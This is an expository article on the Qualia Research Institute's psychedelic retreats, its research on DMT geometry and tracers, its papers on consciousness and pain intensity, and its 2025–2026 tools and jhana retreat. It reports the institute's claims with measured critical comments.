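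QRI pays more attention to the form of an experience than to its subject. One person on a drug may see a jester and another a temple, but both may see surfaces that repeat in the same way. QRI wants descriptions of the repetition because it can be described mathematically.

In 2023 the institute began running retreats under the name HEART, the High Energy Awareness Research Team. At a house in Brazil, participants took mushrooms and ayahuasca, a plant brew that usually contains the psychedelic DMT. The organisers set up laptops around the house running experiments that participants had suggested, and anyone who felt ready could try whichever ones seemed interesting. Gómez Emilsson recalls that the group tried about a hundred approaches in an hour, and he accepts that this left little data on any one of them. This is a sensible way to look for large effects but a poor way to confirm them,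 because when people try a hundred tasks, a few will impress them by chance.

The second retreat concerned 5-MeO-DMT, a drug related to DMT but with rather different effects. It took place in Kaslo, British Columbia, from 2 to 20 September 2023 (Gómez Emilsson, 2024, *If You Blink You'll Miss It*). Gómez Emilsson and two visual artists spent three hours there at roughly a medium dose, inhaling more from a vaporiser whenever the effect faded. They watched moving images and recorded themselves describing what they saw. In Qualia Research Institute's *An Advance in Retreat Tech*, a participant called the Canadian retreat bold and possibly revolutionary, but thought a gentler format would suit people who wanted only one full-strength experience.

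Participants wrote 38 reports, six from Brazil and 32 from Canada. They include technical theories, practical guides and pictures that reproduce what people saw. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which organised the events, judged that it had learned more in those few days than in months or possibly years of less focused work. Discussion among participants can correct a wild interpretation, but it can also make their descriptions more alike, especially if they already know QRI's theories.

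### DMT, tracers and hidden messages

Gómez Emilsson's best-known work began before HEART. In 2016 he classified the patterns that people see on DMT and on psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. He found that textures on psilocybin could repeat in all 17 of the ways a flat pattern can repeat. He thought flat geometry was often not enough to describe the patterns people see on DMT.

Gómez Emilsson argues that the space people see on DMT is often hyperbolic, meaning it has more room around each point than a flat surface does. Exactly six equilateral triangles fit around a point on a flat surface, and adding a seventh makes the surface buckle like the edge of a lettuce leaf. He presented the idea in a lecture at Harvard, and Meyer reported in 2022 that QRI's presentation on the subject had passed a million views.

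He likes such descriptions because anyone can verify the mathematics. Another person can check whether a picture has hyperbolic symmetry, but has to rely on the DMT user's word about whether it matches what they saw.

QRI's Tracer Tool collects more exact reports. Tracers are the trails that moving objects seem to leave behind on psychedelics. A user adjusts the trail of a moving ball on a screen until it looks like the one they remember or are currently seeing, then submits the settings. According to Qualia Computing, tracers flicker at about 30 hertz on DMT and about 15 on psilocybin or LSD. A blue ball leaves a trail that alternates between blue and yellow on DMT, but a solid blue one on 5-MeO-DMT.

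A laboratory could try to reproduce these specific differences. But the users usually know which drug they took, so their expectations may affect the settings. Gómez Emilsson says the results are only data until a theory explains them.

Tracers also make possible what he calls psychedelic cryptography. Qualia Computing's *How to secretly communicate with people on LSD* (2015) shows a moving image in which a sober viewer can barely make out the letter C, next to a simulation of how it looks on 100 micrograms of LSD, where the letter is easier to read. If a trail keeps each part of an image in view for longer, parts that appear one after another can merge into a letter. Researchers often measure how drugs impair thinking, but a message that only an intoxicated person could read would be a case where a drug helps.

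In March 2023 the institute invited artists to make videos of this kind. Gómez-Emilsson (2023) announced the results on 1 June in *Non-Ordinary States of Consciousness Contest*. Members of QRI's network scored each entry from 0 to 10 on three criteria, including how well it separated sober viewers from tripping ones. Three entrants won cash prizes, and the contest brought the institute some press, including a story listed on Vice's *Psychedelic* page. Because the judges came from QRI's network, the scores don't show how well the videos would work on other people.

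### Three papers with Chris Percy

In 2021, QRI promised to publish more in academic journals. Gómez Emilsson and Chris Percy, a collaborator with a background in academic research, published three journal papers in 2022 and 2023.

*The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (2022) is an argument against the view that running the right computation is enough to produce an experience. It uses a thought experiment about a computer whose logic gates and connections are channels of flowing water. Sliding a thin partition down the middle of every channel and gate creates two narrower computers, each doing the same computation with half the water. Removing the partition turns them back into one computer.

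The puzzle is how many minds there are after the partition. If there are two, someone could double the amount of suffering in the world by flipping a switch, without adding any matter, and could then slice again. If there is still only one, two separate computers share it, and it is hard to say where any mind begins or ends.

A defender of the computational view could accept the doubling, since two separate computers running the same program would ordinarily count as two. So the thought experiment doesn't refute the view, but it does make it harder to accept, particularly for anyone who thinks the number of suffering minds matters morally.

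In *The Heavy-Tailed Valence Hypothesis* (2023), Gómez Emilsson and Percy proposed that the intensity of pleasure and pain varies at least a hundredfold. The 0-to-10 scales often used in surveys can suggest that the strongest feelings are only about ten times as intense as the mildest. They asked 97 adults to compare the most intense pain and pleasure they could remember with the second most intense. If feelings had a low maximum intensity, the top two should usually be close together. More than half said the top experience was at least twice as intense as the next, and simulations with a few extreme values fitted the answers better than simulations with a narrow range.

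The authors called this tentative support, which seems right. The sample was small, and participants answered from memory. No one can yet check whether "twice as intense" means the same thing to two people, or whether it means a real doubling to either of them.

The last of the three, *Don't Forget the Boundary Problem!* (2023), begins with the binding problem, the question of how the activity of billions of neurons can add up to one experience. The boundary problem is the question of why that experience stops where it does, so that a person is one subject rather than a crowd of tiny ones or a part of something larger.

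Gómez Emilsson and Percy looked for the boundary in the brain's electromagnetic field. They suggested that the field could close off into pockets, each of which would be one subject. The boundary is topological, meaning that it depends on features that smooth bending and stretching don't change, such as whether a surface is closed. Qualia Computing's *Consciousness Isn't Substrate-Neutral* gives two reasons for favoring this answer. Such boundaries are objective, so all observers would agree on them however they were moving. They also have physical effects, so evolution could have used them.

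The paper offers a possible mechanism and a programme for testing it, but its authors had not found a pocket of the right size and duration in a living brain. Electromagnetic theories of consciousness are also a minority position among researchers, as QRI acknowledges on its wiki.

The two men were still working on the problem in October 2026, when they presented a five-step framework for making such theories precise. A theorist would have to name the physical material, say how it changes over time, decide which transformations leave the important structure intact, show how the material divides into segments, and explain what each segment feels like. Gómez Emilsson wrote in Qualia Computing that a deeper challenge was to explain how activity spread through space becomes one experience with causal power. This challenge had led them to explore nonclassical physics, and he joked that they might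 be "coming out as quantum mind folks".

### Why he doubts that digital computers are conscious

His view of digital computers follows from this work. In *Costs of Embodiment*, Gómez Emilsson gives three arguments that creating conscious experience in an ordinary digital computer is difficult, intractable or impossible. First, digital computation does not seem able to bind information into one experience. Second, a machine can match a person's inputs and outputs without having the same internal causes. Third, even someone who tried to copy those causes would lack a full understanding of physics at the deepest level.

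He does not rule out conscious machines. Meyer wrote in 2022 that, in the institute's view, digital computers will stay unconscious "until they recruit physical fields" for computing as a whole. A device built to compute with fields might therefore be conscious.

The argument about inputs and outputs counts against judging a machine by its behaviour alone. Many functionalists already accept it, since they also care about a machine's internal organisation. They disagree with QRI about binding. They can reply that a system binds information when its parts use that information together, and that no physical field has to hold it in one place. Percy has since made a quiz about the dispute, and the institute promoted the quiz at its 2025 fundraiser.

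### Johnson's ideas and the turn to extreme pain

The institute kept Johnson's main commitments after he left. The wiki still presents qualia formalism and structuralism as core views of the institute. Valence realism is one of three principles in an ethical outlook that Gómez Emilsson calls "Team Consciousness". The other two are that an experience matters equally wherever and whenever it occurs, and that amounts matter, so a billion people in torment is worse than one person in torment.

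He also still uses the Symmetry Theory of Valence (STV). In Qualia Computing he credited it to Johnson and gave the link between symmetry and valence as one reason to study jhana, or deep meditative absorption. At the conference in Copenhagen that October, he had a new idea for modelling valence while doing a divination exercise with paintings by the surrealist Remedios Varo. The idea uses the Helmholtz decomposition, a standard way to split a flow into a part that spreads out or converges and a part that swirls.

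But little of the institute's academic publishing has been about STV. Its review of 2024 lists two papers published that year and three under review, and the STV paper promised in 2022 is not among them.

Extreme suffering has become more prominent in the institute's work. If the worst pains are hundreds of times worse than mild ones, preventing a few of them could do more good than easing many mild ones. One of the papers under review in 2024, by Alfredo Parra, Percy and Gómez Emilsson, applied this reasoning to cluster headache, which causes attacks of excruciating pain around one eye. They argued that the condition affects as many people as multiple sclerosis but receives far less research money.

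Parra also leads ClusterFree, a campaign for DMT as a treatment for cluster headache. In January 2026 Gómez Emilsson was in Mexico partly to find allies for it, and wrote in Qualia Computing that attention and resources were the only bottleneck. That may be too simple, because showing that DMT works would take clinical trials. The comparison with multiple sclerosis is a good reason to fund research on cluster headache, but it isn't evidence for the treatment.

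### What became of the plans for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024 the institute said it would release more tools, publish more academic work and do more about extreme suffering. It expected to release four tools "very soon": one for simulating the lines along which attention seems to flow, one for picturing pain, one for reproducing psychedelic visuals, and a set of questionnaires meant to improve on a standard measure of mystical experience.

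The visual tool came out in 2025 as the Oscilleditor. The pain tool seems to have become the Tactile Visualizer, which was still a prototype in November 2025. ClusterFree was the clearest progress on suffering. In July 2025 QRI helped run QUALIUS, a retreat in Crete planned for about 35 researchers, and led its sessions on formal models of unusual states.

The Oscilleditor puts a grid of oscillators over a photograph. Each is like a small clock that speeds up or slows down in response to the others. In the standard model of this kind, named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, the phase θ of oscillator *i* (how far it has got through its cycle) changes as follows:

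dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ K(dᵢⱼ) sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed, and K, which QRI calls the coupling kernel, determines how strongly two oscillators at a distance d affect each other. The two tend to fall into step if K is positive and to end up half a cycle apart if it is negative.

Gómez Emilsson hypothesises that different drugs change the kernel in different ways. On 5-MeO-DMT, the oscillators would pull their neighbours into step until the whole field moved together. On DMT, each would push its immediate neighbours out of step but pull the next ones into step, producing competing patches. The simulation in Qualia Computing's *QRI Meetup in Amsterdam on January 25th 2025* behaves this way, with checkerboards under the DMT-like kernel and large coherent areas under the 5-MeO-DMT-like one.

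The institute then asked more than 200 experienced drug users to rate how closely various animations resembled the effects of particular drugs. Gómez Emilsson says that a few features were enough to predict which drug an animation would suggest. That would be an advance on verbal description. But the ratings show which images people associate with each drug, and many brain processes could lead to the same image.

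In November 2025 the Qualia Research Institute (QRI) set out its plans for 2026, which were to publish peer-reviewed papers to validate its main lines of research, develop technologies to ease pain and improve well-being, and incubate startups. The largest event it then announced was an eight-week retreat in Tepoztlán, Mexico, from 4 May to 28 June. *2026 Retreat* lists a paper on coupling kernels as the main product, along with software to classify the stages of jhana. On the same page, QRI identifies coordination, not money, as the obstacle to progress, although it had recently been asking donors for money.

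The advance plan described a comparison between jhana and "meditation", but Gómez Emilsson later said it was between jhana and 5-MeO-DMT. Advanced meditators had told him that the drug took them through states they recognised as particular jhanas, and he knew of no systematic study of the resemblance. Both states are also usually very pleasant and contain little detail, which should make them easier to model.

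The 25 participants spent three weeks preparing methods before the meditation retreat, and later rated how closely animations resembled each jhana or level of 5-MeO-DMT they had just experienced. They also tried new questionnaires, perception tasks, drawings and ways of interviewing one another. Gómez Emilsson said they had tried many methods to see which worked, and that some had not.

Participants who had just finished the meditation retreat rated the entries in a contest to depict the jhanas. Two advanced meditators interviewed the raters to work out which jhanas they had reached. This is a better check than asking people to classify themselves, though it relies on the interviewers' judgement.

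In October 2026 he presented the work in Copenhagen at Models of Consciousness, a conference of more than 250 people. By then QRI had published a first set of essays and simulations from the retreat. He said a more rigorous academic analysis would come next, followed by as much of the data as the institute could share without identifying people who wanted to stay anonymous.
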